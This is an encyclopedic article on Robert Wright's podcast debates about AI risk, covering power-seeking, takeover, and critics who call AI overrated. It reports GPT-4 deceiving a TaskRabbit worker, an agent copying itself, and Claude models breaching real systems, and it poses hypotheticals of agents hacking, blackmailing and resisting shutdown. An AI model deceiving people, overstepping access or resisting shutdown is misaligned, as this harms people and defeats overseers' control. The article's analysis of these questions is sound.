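# Robert Wright's podcast conversations on AI risk

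## Robert Wright, his podcasts and the 2010 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who has questioned people about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2010, first on the video site Bloggingheads.tv and then on his Nonzero podcast. His books are mostly about evolution and religion. *The Moral Animal* brought evolutionary psychology to a wide readership, *The Evolution of God* was a Pulitzer finalist, and *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) argues that modern science supports Buddhism's main claims about the mind. The book closest to his thinking on AI, *Nonzero* (2000), argues that non-zero-sum dealings have largely shaped human history, according to Lichtenberg's *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (2026). In a non-zero-sum situation, one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Two countries can both gain from trade, for example,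 or both lose nearly everything in a nuclear war.

In 2005, years before podcasts became a mass medium, Wright co-founded Bloggingheads.tv, a site where two people talked by webcam from their homes or offices. Ezra Klein, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Megan McArdle appeared there as young writers. Wright's programme on the site, The Wright Show, later became the Nonzero podcast, which he publishes with his NonZero Newsletter. He had written about computers since 1983, when he interviewed the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He also wrote Time magazine's cover story on Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today* (2026) that he made it a story about consciousness because brute-force chess did not seem to him a very interesting kind of AI.

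### The terms of the argument

Many of Wright's questions to his guests are ultimately about whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The most drastic worry is about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), has warned about this for longer than almost anyone.

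In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky explained how such a system might arise. Suppose an AI becomes good enough at computer science to improve itself. An improvement of size δ makes it somewhat smarter, which lets it find a further improvement of size kδ, then one of k²δ, and so on. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each step is bigger than the last and the system keeps improving until it reaches some very high limit. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion. If k stays below 1, the steps shrink and their total never exceeds δ/(1 − k). With k at one half, for example, the total is at most twice the first step. Nobody knows which case holds. Yudkowsky complained that critics tried to settle the matter by diagnosing the people who worry about it,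 when k depends on facts about algorithms.

People often call such an explosion the singularity, a word Yudkowsky has since given up because it has collected too many incompatible meanings.

A very capable machine would be less frightening if its builders had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If they have not, one reason to expect trouble is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. A system built to cure a disease and one built to make money on the stock market will both do better with more computers and influence, and worse if somebody switches them off. Neither needs to value power for its own sake to seek it. Shapira treats this as something like a theorem about ideal goal-seekers, but he allows that it may be hard to prove for any particular large language model,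 the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT. That is a sizeable concession, since these are the systems the companies have built.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. The figure means little unless the speaker says what counts as disaster and by what date, and Wright insisted on both before he would give Shapira a number. A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, and some people who think this call themselves doomers.

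### What record there is

Full transcripts exist for only a few of these conversations. Two of the most useful are Wright's conversation with Shapira and *The God We Deserve*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Software produced the transcript of the second, and the publisher warns of errors. Both date from June 2026, when Wright was promoting *The God Test*, his book on AI, and he was the guest on both. Because so few other transcripts exist, Wright's recent opinions are easier to quote exactly than most of what his guests have told him over the years.

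For a typical Nonzero episode, the public gets audio or video and a list of timestamped topics. In *The Ideology Behind AI*, Wright (2026) talked with Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI for nearly an hour and a half, and the only text accompanying the recording is nine short headings. Headings reliably identify the subjects discussed, but they don't record the answers. In the notes to an earlier interview with Shapira, for example, Wright lists "Does intelligence want power?" at 12:45 and the next topic at 19:24. The two men therefore spent between six and seven minutes on the question, but a reader can't tell from the notes what they concluded.

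At 45:41 in that interview they moved into Overtime, the last part of many episodes, which is open only to paying subscribers. Wright occasionally unlocks one of these segments, as he did in November 2026 with an argument about China and AI. By then AI had become the programme's main subject, and at least eight of the twelve items he posted between 3 and 24 November dealt with it. Guests' own shows sometimes republish a conversation too. For example, 80,000 Hours cross-posted Wright's January 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, one of its hosts, as *The truth about Effective Altruism*.

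Older material is even less well documented. For instance, the archive page for one Bloggingheads.tv conversation (2008) still offers a video player and an mp3 file, but no transcript.

### Bloggingheads as an early stage for AI risk

Around 2010, most people who heard about AI risk dismissed it, and some laughed. Bloggingheads nevertheless hosted a series of long conversations between Yudkowsky and scientists and writers from outside his circle. The first notable one, with Horgan in 2008, went badly. Horgan has said this was because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized an optimistic view of the singularity. Yudkowsky in fact rejects most of Kurzweil's picture. He does not think anyone can use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive, he does not expect humans to merge with machines before superintelligence, and he thinks good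 outcomes will take hard work that the key people may have little incentive to do.

Yudkowsky's conversation with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, probably dates from the late summer of 2009. Aaronson announced it on his blog in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* ("diavlog" was Bloggingheads' word for a video dialogue), and a commenter mentioned that the site had recently caused outrage by inviting creationists. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who had left the site over this dispute, discussed it in *Robert Wright Speaks…* on 5 September 2009.

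Aaronson and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how soon machines would match human intelligence. One reader took Aaronson to have said that this would take more than a thousand years, and demanded to know what a human could do that a computer would not be able to do within twenty. Aaronson replied only, "Write your comment." Large language models could do that well before the twenty years were up. But Aaronson was fairer to Yudkowsky than many of his readers were. He thought obsession was sensible for anyone who believed that the singularity was near and that present actions had a fighting chance of steering it. He also refused to dismiss a claim because the person making it sounded like a know-it-all child. By November 2026, when Aaronson was back as Wright's guest, Bloggingheads.tv was describing him as a former AI alignment researcher.

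The statistician Andrew Gelman talked with Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads in October 2009 and wrote in *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) that it was fun. In 2010 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci went through the assumptions behind the singularity with Yudkowsky to see whether the idea was plausible. That conversation is the best preserved of the early ones because two volunteers transcribed it and MIRI published the transcript, as MIRI's *New Transcript* records.

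Yudkowsky also asked for suggestions on LessWrong, the rationality forum he founded. Replies to his post *With whom shall I diavlog?* included votes for Aaronson and one for Wright, as the founder of Bloggingheads. Another reader told Yudkowsky that he came across badly on video, ignored the substance of what his partners said and often crossed the line from confidence into pomposity. Under another post, *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky*, a newcomer urged him to talk to Wright, describing him as a good interviewer with a sense of humour whose thesis in *Nonzero* they could argue about.

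### The 2010 conversation

Wright and Yudkowsky debated in 2010. Wright reissued the recording for paying subscribers on 28 April 2023 as *Golden Oldie: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*, on a page with no transcript or show notes. The written evidence of what they said is patchy and comes mostly from listeners who critiqued the debate on LessWrong afterwards and from Wright's recollections sixteen years later. The listeners focused on whether evolution has a purpose, while Wright mainly remembers asking about power.

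Wright asked Yudkowsky why a machine would seek power, a natural question for the writer of *The Moral Animal*. He reasoned that humans want power because those of our ancestors who gained status tended to leave more descendants, and that machines have no such evolutionary history. When Wright told the story to Shapira, he did not repeat Yudkowsky's answer. He said only that the conversation was too short for Yudkowsky to convince him.

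In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once held the title of research director at Yudkowsky's institute, laid out the argument the institute was making that year in order to reject it. According to that argument, an advanced general AI built without a design that provably keeps it friendly would probably improve itself very fast and become a superhuman mind. Like the vast majority of possible minds, it would have values that do not fit our complicated and fragile ones well enough to keep us happy, or to keep us around. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises.

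The danger in that chain of reasoning comes from indifference rather than a will to power, since most possible minds would have no particular use for us. Wright's question still points to a gap, because an indifferent machine might leave people alone. The argument needs instrumental convergence to fill that gap. The machine would have reason to act against people because they control resources it could use and can turn it off. Wright was right that evolution explains the human appetite for power, but it does not follow that only evolution can produce one. He later put his question to others who share Yudkowsky's fears.

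Wright had also come to argue that evolution may have a purpose. The Christian Transhumanist Podcast lists the "myths" he rejects: that a higher purpose would require spooky forces, that something other than natural selection would have to drive evolution, that evolution has no direction, and that only an intelligent being could have given it a purpose. In 2009 the biologist Jerry Coyne accused him of having God guide the process. Wright's reply, reproduced in Irtiqa's *Robert Wright on Colbert* (2009), quoted his own book's description of its account as materialist. He does claim that evolution has a direction, from self-copying molecules to cells, then to societies and finally to something like a global community. He thinks this direction is at least a hint that natural selection is itself part of a larger design.

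Yudkowsky rejected this. According to one listener, he objected that the biosphere does not behave like a thing with a goal, because its parts conflict with one another. Another listener defended Yudkowsky's side by pointing out that we know how evolution works, and that nothing like an instruction to make intelligent life was present at the start. A third noted that Wright had already responded to this claim in the video by asking how anyone could know that.

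LessWrong readers got further with the problem than the debate had. One asked the others to imagine that our world is a computer program somebody set up to solve a problem by simulated evolution. Evolution would then have a purpose. The reply was that it still would not act purposefully, because it would contain no representation of the goal, which even a thermostat has. This distinction helps Wright, because it means a blind mechanism could still have a purpose behind it. But it also shows how little he had established, since a process can move reliably in one direction without implying a plan, as a river does when it runs downhill. Another reader, who had sided with Wright towards the end of the debate, argued that the evidence could be explained without a purpose, because observers can only find themselves in a part of the universe able to produce them and so would see a history that seems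 to lead up to intelligence in any case. Seven years later, in *Michael Shermer and Robert Wright on evolution and “purpose”* (2017), Coyne was still asking for evidence of anything beyond nature, and he accused Wright of smuggling purpose into a natural process.

The most interesting comment was about the audience. The commenter found it frustrating to watch Yudkowsky talk to outsiders and tried to explain why using "inferential distance", the amount that one person would have to tell another before they could agree. The distance is zero bits if the two already know and believe the same things, and one bit if the answer to a single yes-or-no question would close the gap. The commenter guessed that a judge who starts out closer to debater A than to debater B will pick A more than half the time, whoever has the better case. LessWrong readers had spent years reading Yudkowsky, so they probably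 started out closer to him. Wright had several books full of historical evidence, from Polynesian chiefdoms to the Mongol Empire, but almost none of it came up, because he asked about Yudkowsky's field and Yudkowsky did not ask about his.

Wright remembers the tone of the debate differently from the LessWrong commenter, who heard a generous interviewer and a guest in attack mode. He told Shapira that he had gone in finding Yudkowsky annoying and wondering who this man was who was so sure of himself, and that he sounds "kind of like a dick" on the recording. He said Yudkowsky turned out to be open-minded about the purpose argument, though not persuaded by it. Wright and the commenter were each harder on their own side.

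Wright's other recollection, that the Yudkowsky of 2010 was "mid-transition" from singularity enthusiast to doomer, needs qualifying. Shapira objected that the change had happened more like 22 years before their conversation. Wright partly conceded, saying that Yudkowsky was already fairly doomer-ish but still talked like someone rethinking his position. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Yudkowsky was then "more doomer than not", and less distraught than today. Goertzel's 2010 summary supports this amended version, because the institute's argument for catastrophe was complete by then. Wright probably noticed Yudkowsky's tone at the time rather than a change in his views. The change still interests Wright. In the autumn of 2026, Bloggingheads.tv listed an Overtime segment with Leahy on how Yudkowsky became a doomer.

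## Interviews with people who warn of an AI catastrophe

Wright asked Yudkowsky in 2010 why a machine would seek power, and the question keeps coming up in Wright's interviews with Liron Shapira. Shapira is a programmer and entrepreneur who campaigns for a pause in AI development and hosts the podcast Doom Debates. He calls Yudkowsky his most formative influence and tries to explain Yudkowsky's ideas in terms ordinary listeners can follow. Wright thought someone needed to do this. He said Yudkowsky talks about AI takeover as if it were a problem in formal logic, while most people want to hear how it would actually happen. He suggested a novel or a streaming series that started in the present and showed how machines came to run the planet.

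Their conversation *In Defense of AI Doomerism* (2024) combines a long interview from 6 May 2024 with a segment from 15 May, the day after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. Shapira published a transcript of the free part as *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* (2025). They recorded *The Allure and Danger of Agentic AI* (2026) on 10 March 2026, and Shapira's transcript of its free part is *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*. An interview in October 2025 dealt with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Only timestamped topics are available for that interview, in Wright's *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* (2025) and Shapira's *Robert Wright Interrogates the Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Doom Position* (2025).

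In 2024 Shapira put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040, though he is still saving for retirement. He defined doom as the loss of more than 99% of all the value the future could have held. Wright asked how anyone could calculate that when the future may go on forever, and Shapira switched to a simpler definition, the loss of all human value in the universe.

### Would a machine want power?

Wright himself gave the usual answer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs raw materials, some of which are in human bodies, and it needs control of the planet to get them. Shapira said this kind of instrumental convergence was a large part of his view, and he gave an everyday example. Someone who watched him drive all over town might think he loves cars, when he only wants chocolate and has to drive to the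 shop.

Wright accepted that a machine might seek power as a means to an end, but he didn't think this gave it the human appetite for more. A machine told to make a billion paperclips might crush thousands of people in the process, he argued, but it would stop at a billion. Elon Musk, by contrast, succeeded in electric cars and then looked for the next industry, and Wright asked why a machine would do that.

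Shapira had several answers, some better than others. He first said that many problems have no end state. An AI that runs a country's missile defences, for example, never finishes its job, because rival countries have AIs too. If its owners wanted to turn it off, it might tell them that they had a 42% chance of being destroyed within five years and recommend leaving it on. Wright said that was fine as long as it was only a recommendation. The example works for open-ended jobs, which governments and companies have plenty of, but it doesn't address a finite goal such as making a billion paperclips.

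Shapira also argued that an AI content with what it has will lose its resources to others that want more, and that a superintelligent AI will foresee this and rewrite itself to be what he calls "hardcore". But this argument assumes that grasping agents already exist, so it can't explain where the first one comes from.

Shapira's best answer was that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably stops. Yudkowsky's institute calls the missing property corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Wright pointed out that chatbots seem to try to follow orders. Shapira replied that they learned this from people who rated their answers in conversation. No rater had ever marked a model down for writing and running a program that then spread across the internet. Developers have since trained agents on long computer tasks, so this gap in their training is narrower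 than it was in 2024, but no training can cover everything an agent might meet.

Bostrom has a more direct reply to the example of the billion paperclips. A machine can never be completely certain that it has made exactly a billion, so it always has some reason to count again, guard the pile and acquire more resources for both. This is true only of a machine that tries to maximize its chance of success, and Wright was more or less asking whether real systems work like that.

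Wright was still unpersuaded at the end of the free part of the episode. He could imagine an AI causing mayhem while pursuing a goal, but not one that reached its goal and then wanted new goals of its own. He returned to the subject the following year in *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse* (2025), an interview with the AI researcher David Krueger. His notes to that episode list the paperclip problem again, followed by the question of whether advanced AIs will be insatiable.

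Wright told Shapira that people who worry AI won't share human values have it backwards. Deception is common among humans, he argued, and a human with superintelligence, especially a man, would try to take over the world. Models that learn from human writing absorb some of this. That is a good argument against Wright's original reason for doubting that machines would want power, which was that they lack our evolutionary history. A model trained on human writing may pick up the desire for power from the text. Shapira agreed that the danger was real and listed it as reason number five out of twenty-five.

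### What evolution proves

Shapira also tried an argument from biology, chosen with Wright in mind. He asked Wright to imagine the two of them on the bare Earth four billion years ago, with Shapira predicting that protein machines would appear and be bent on surviving and copying themselves. Wright would ask why the machines should care about that. Shapira's answer was that nothing has to care at the start, because whatever copies itself best becomes most of what exists. He thinks superintelligence would similarly settle into the relentless pursuit of goals. He compared this to dog breeding, where breeders can produce a dog with little interest in other dogs, but the interest returns a few generations after they stop.

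Wright replied that a forecaster on the early Earth could also have explained the mechanism, natural selection. He then offered a mechanism for AI. Companies and governments choose which systems to use, and they want ones that solve problems creatively, as they would want a chief executive to. That means giving the systems freedom to invent their own sub-goals. In an arms race, companies and governments also worry less about risk. Wright said he could easily see this getting out of hand.

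That was a real concession, though it doesn't establish Shapira's conclusion. Customers select for products that take initiative, but also for products that stop when told. Similarly, the dog keeps the traits its breeders want for as long as they keep breeding it. Shapira's conclusion requires a point at which people no longer do the selecting.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead compares training an AI to natural selection, since both processes select for results. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet food and sex rather than the goal of having descendants. Those desires led to descendants under the conditions of the time, but people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. So a process can select hard for one result and produce a mind that wants something else, and the difference may not show until the mind has new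 options. Wright and Shapira discussed this comparison for nearly twelve minutes in October 2025.

The comparison with human evolution shows that you don't necessarily get what you train for, but Yudkowsky still needs instrumental convergence to argue that whatever an AI ends up wanting would be fatal to us. Developers, unlike natural selection, can also use foresight to test and retrain a model. Yudkowsky answers that after the first failure of a system strong enough to take over, nobody may be in a position to retrain it. Shapira lists this "first try" problem as a separate topic later in the same interview.

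By March 2026 Wright had his own evolutionary argument for how AI might take over. He told Shapira he found it more convincing than the usual argument, that any superintelligence would tend towards takeover. In his version, if a vast number of agents have a lot of autonomy, only one needs the goal of copying itself and gaining control. The mutations that led to humans were also individually unlikely, he argued, but evolution is very good at keeping the useful ones.

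If each of a million agents independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million agents it is over 99.99%. But agents are often copies of the same few models, so they may nearly all have the trait or nearly all lack it. An agent that wants control would also have to overcome people, and possibly other agents, to get it. Still, Wright can use this argument to take the risk of a takeover seriously without settling his old question, because the argument doesn't require AI in general to want anything.

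### Has any AI gone rogue?

In 2024 Wright asked Shapira for a concrete example of an AI seeking power, set in the present or near future and not involving paperclips. Shapira first said he preferred to think about the pure logic of the situation. Wright replied that Yudkowsky starts off the same way, and Shapira apologized and tried again.

Shapira's example was a man who sells skateboards online and asks GPT-5, then unreleased, to boost his business. GPT-5 gives him a program to run, which is an AI agent now outside OpenAI's control. The agent breaks into poorly defended computers because free computing power helps it sell skateboards. Wright asked what would happen if the man had told it to do nothing illegal. Shapira said this would only start an argument about what the rule covers, since some legal pollution statistically kills people. He added that the agent might blackmail a marketing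 expert into working for nothing, or pose as his virtual girlfriend. This still sounded to Wright like an unfortunate mishap rather than a new form of life that wants to kill us.

Wright brought up the real case they discussed. Before GPT-4 came out, testers had it try to hire people on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. When one worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. Prompted to reason out loud, it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The testers were from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, though Wright believed they were from Microsoft.

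Wright asked whether the model's reasoning revealed a motive or only imitated what a person might say at that point. Shapira conceded that it might be imitation. He was more worried about a model that works out for itself that lying is the best way to get something done, since removing examples of deceit from its training text would not prevent that. Wright's question was a good one, but the example was weak because the testers had set the task and were watching.

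Wright and Shapira's example in March 2026 was OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into an agent that acts without waiting for instructions. As Wright remembered the story, its creator was travelling and told the agent he hoped nobody would steal his laptop, and the agent copied itself to his computer at home. Wright said it can't have copied the underlying model, which was not public, and probably copied whatever it needed to call the model from another machine. Shapira, who splits the case for doom into whether AI can kill us and whether it will, was calmer than Wright and said people could still switch these agents off.

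Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Both men could claim some support from this. The models showed the disregard that Shapira had predicted for the skateboard agent, but nothing in the finding suggests that they wanted more after finishing their tasks. When Krueger returned in August 2026 for *The AI Safety Vibe Shift*, he and Wright spent about seventeen minutes on a breakout at OpenAI, which Wright called "the warning shot heard round the world" in his notes.

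### Losing control slowly

Krueger, of the University of Montréal, co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment with David Duvenaud, who has worked at Anthropic. Krueger's first interview with Wright, in September 2025, began with the sudden takeover in Yudkowsky's book and then turned to gradual disempowerment, in which AI gains economic and political roles until people no longer control much. Wright has called this a boiling-frog version of the story because people barely notice AI gaining power at their expense.

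A sudden takeover requires a machine that can seize power and has a reason to, but a gradual one requires neither. A company replaces a department with software because its competitors did, then a ministry does the same, and each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. There may never be a day when shutting the systems down looks reasonable. This makes Wright's question about the will to power much less important, and it fits well with what he had said in 2024 about arms races and latitude. It is hard to tell whether a gradual takeover has begun, because its early stages would look just like ordinary automation, which societies have survived many times. For the same reason, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea. Wright and Krueger went on to discuss whether people can and should stay in the loop.

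Shapira's enthusiasm shows how the slow version might feel to someone living through it. In March 2026 he was running four coding agents, which he likened to having a million dollars a year to spend on engineers, and he had more or less stopped calling himself a software engineer. He said he loved it and that it had to stop, and compared himself to Homer Simpson accepting a doughnut from the devil. Wright said that AI is "almost irresistible at a personal level", and that this is part of how it takes over the world.

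### Extinction and nearer harms

A common complaint about doomers is that talk of extinction draws attention away from more immediate harms. Wright and Shapira discussed this complaint for more than nine minutes in October 2025. In 2024 Shapira had called biased AI "small potatoes" next to an uncontrollable superintelligence. Wright was already quite worried about mundane risks. He thought the speed of change alone could cause a global catastrophe, even if people never lost control of AI.

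By 2026 Wright and Shapira were spending much of their time discussing jobs. Wright argued that new technology has usually created as many jobs as it destroyed, but that this takes time and AI moves fast. He also argued that it doesn't help much if businesses use AI to expand rather than to fire people. His newsletter, for example, competes for a fixed amount of attention, so any readers it gains with AI are lost by someone who used to employ people. He wanted optimists to name something a desk worker will do better than a language model in five years. Shapira's evidence was that the thumbnail images for his videos used to take five hours and now take a person about a minute.

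According to Wright, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, welcomes anyone who thinks slower AI development would be better, whether or not they fear extinction. But a pause in training bigger models would do less to protect office workers' jobs than to improve humanity's chances of survival because, as Wright noted, people would keep finding new uses for existing models. Shapira thinks AI currently does far more good than harm, so he can't cite present harms as the start of the catastrophe he predicts. He admits that this makes his case very hard to sell.

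### What the guests want done

Shapira wants a pause because he thinks alignment may be a fifty-year research problem, which a company can't solve on the side while it races to release products. He compared it to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians had already been working on that question for more than fifty years. Wright didn't think the comparison held, because he saw so much of the AI problem as social. Shapira said the problem was both social and technical, because somebody also has to make sure that a program able to write its own successor passes on the right goals.

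Shapira argued that the companies were not coping, citing the number of safety-minded people who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who went on to found Anthropic, had given a P(doom) of 10 to 25%, Christiano 50% and Daniel Kokotajlo 70%. Wright, playing the part of OpenAI's publicist, replied that these people were obviously hard to please. Shapira granted that people who choose to work on safety tend to have high estimates. He also conceded, when Wright asked, that Christiano had never publicly criticized OpenAI. Kokotajlo's departure is the strongest of these cases, because he wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

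Wright was sympathetic to the pause movement but frank about how small it was. About a dozen people had come to Shapira's latest protest, and his best turnout was around 45. Wright asked how a pause could happen when Chinese companies were in the race and Meta was giving away models nearly as good as the best. Shapira did not really have a plan. He said that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause would have changed little if it had succeeded, but that it made it possible to discuss the idea. He thought more highly of the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that followed, because the heads of the leading labs signed it and nobody could call the worry fringe any more.

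Wright interviewed two other advocates of a pause on consecutive days in April 2025. In *The case for alarm about artificial intelligence* (2025), he and Elmore discussed why she started PauseAI US and "the danger of AI safety sellouts". In *How to Not Lose Control of AI* (2025), he and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organize the 2023 letter, discussed loss of control as the biggest risk and how to get the attention of the national-security community. That audience matters because fear of China is the standard American argument against slowing down. An official who believed that a superintelligence would escape the control of whichever country built it would have a selfish reason to want limits on both sides.

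*AI and Existential Risk*, Wright's July 2023 interview with Connor Leahy, then of the AI company Conjecture, dealt partly with distrust of AI companies. One heading gives Leahy's advice not to trust them, and others cover open-source AI and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Wright shared this distrust. In 2024 he was suspicious of the hope of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that powerful AI would arrive soon and then improve slowly, since whatever made it arrive soon would probably also make it improve quickly. Altman was also reassured by the limits of hardware while raising money to remove them. By November 2026 Leahy was running ControlAI's American operation and, according to Bloggingheads.tv, discussing with Wright whether recent "warning shots" would be enough to bring about adequate regulation.

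Andrea Miotti, also of ControlAI, talked with Wright about a system of AI inspections in *Averting a Superintelligence Takeover* (2026), a week after the March interview with Shapira. They discussed which precursors of superintelligence to watch for and how well the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. They spent the longest stretch, about seventeen of the fifty minutes, on geopolitical obstacles. Wright had told Shapira that America and China should build the kind of transparency and trust that helped prevent nuclear war, while admitting that AI is harder in some ways.

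Limits on AI may be harder to verify than limits on uranium enrichment. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, much as they count centrifuges. But Shapira said in 2024 that he thinks better algorithms will eventually let superintelligence run on little power. His evidence is the human brain, which by his figure uses 12 watts. If he is right, inspecting large data centres would work for a while and then stop working, possibly without the inspectors noticing.

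## Debates with critics who think AI is overrated

Wright needed persuading in his conversation with Shapira, but with guests who think AI is overrated, he argues that language models are more capable than those guests think.

The dispute matters for AI risk because one common argument against regulating AI is that its abilities are limited. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants very little regulation because he thinks AI systems are less powerful, and are improving more slowly, than people say. Wright discussed Casado's views in August 2024 with Nathan Labenz, the entrepreneur who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, in a joint episode titled *Understanding AI "Understanding"*, which has a transcript. If a model only imitates understanding, its impressive answers are little evidence of whether a later model could run a company or design a weapon. Forecasts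 of powerful AI seem stronger if the model has some of the machinery of understanding. But the link between understanding and risk is loose, since a virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything.

### What Wright got backwards in 1984

In 1983 Wright was researching an article on AI for The Wilson Quarterly when one of Hinton's colleagues told him to see Hinton for "the gospel" on neural networks. Most AI researchers were then trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols, as a mathematician does in a proof. Hinton wanted to build networks of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that would all work at once. Wright still remembers how energetically Hinton said "massive parallelism". Wright heard a lot of optimism about the method but nothing about the dangers Hinton would warn of forty years later.

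Wright's article in the Winter 1984 issue described a network in which each node stood for one sense of a word, so that "throw" had one node for hurling a ball and another for hosting a party. The design came from a psychologist who had written a paper with Hinton, and it required people to tell the machine what words mean. Wright assumed there was no other way, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the field did too. He traced the idea to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The proposal was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

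In 2023, GPT-4 prompted Wright to return to his article. He also watched a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), an excerpt from *The God Test*, Wright admits that he had it exactly backwards. He suspects that Hinton's understanding was also incomplete in 1983.

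### How a language model places words

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text without being given a dictionary. After each error, the training procedure slightly changes the strength of the model's internal connections to improve its next prediction. In the process, each word acquires a long list of numbers, called a vector, which works like a position on a map.

In the NonZero Newsletter's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Wright uses animals to explain how AI models map the meanings of words. If one axis is deadliness and the other is speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and about 7.3 from the tiger, so it counts as more similar to the scorpion. A third axis for size would move the tiger even further away. Real models have thousands of axes, and nobody labels them in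 advance. Words with similar meanings end up close together, so "apple" is nearer to "banana" than to "Appalachia", which it resembles only in spelling.

Wright argues against the phrase "stochastic parrot", the linguist Emily Bender's name for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. He told Labenz that a parrot can repeat a sentence but can't paraphrase one. To replace "car" with "automobile", a system must connect the two words by something other than their letters. This is a good argument, but it only shows that a model represents how words relate to each other. A critic can accept that and still ask what connects the words to the world.

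Labenz had stronger evidence that the representations are real. Anthropic's researchers had found the pattern that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model and amplified it. When people asked this version how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Other researchers had edited a model to say that Michael Jordan played a different sport. The change held when they reworded the question, and it didn't affect answers about other basketball players. In both cases, altering a representation changed the model's answers to match, so the concepts can't just be something that people read into the numbers.

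### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, answering written questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He uses a rule book to choose which symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside believe somebody in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand it, and he thought nothing else in the room did either. He concluded that a computer running a program has syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, meaning a connection between the symbols and what they stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also drew the broader conclusion that minds must come from biological processes, which a computer can at best simulate.

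Wright thinks language models have refuted Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle's rule book turns one string of shapes into another without using anything like a map of meanings. A language model has such a map and uses it to produce its answers.

Searle also demanded intentionality, which means being about something. The word "apple" has to connect to actual apples. Wright takes this seriously as an objection to text-only models, and he told Labenz that Casado might be right about those. But Wright writes that a model that also handles images would recognize a real apple. If you point a phone at one, the model can name it, tell you that it's a fruit and suggest a dessert.

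Wright's essay doesn't address Searle's reply to this argument. In the same 1980 paper, Searle imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the symbols coming from a television camera. The man in the room still sees only symbols and doesn't know where they come from. The map of meanings faces a similar objection, because the man could in principle do all of a language model's arithmetic on paper without learning any Chinese. Wright is right that Searle's rule book is a poor description of today's systems, but he hasn't shown that the room understands anything, unless one accepts his definition of understanding.

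By that definition, a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way human brains do when people experience understanding. Wright leaves out whether the system itself has any experience, because nobody can observe that. This is sensible because it gives the two sides something they can investigate. But he admits that nobody knows how brains represent meaning, so half of the comparison is missing. He claims only that language models have some elements of understanding, which is easier to defend than his headline.

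Labenz didn't think machines had to resemble us at all. He said that a bat can find an apple by echo and he can't, so the bat may have a way of knowing that he lacks.

### Gary Marcus on prediction and understanding

On 13 February 2024, Wright debated whether AI is overrated with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI. Marcus had given his main objection in the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). He said the real problem was getting a machine to understand people, objects and the relationships between them, and that researchers were avoiding it by using huge databases as a proxy. He wanted a new approach that gives explicit, top-down knowledge the same standing as learning from data.

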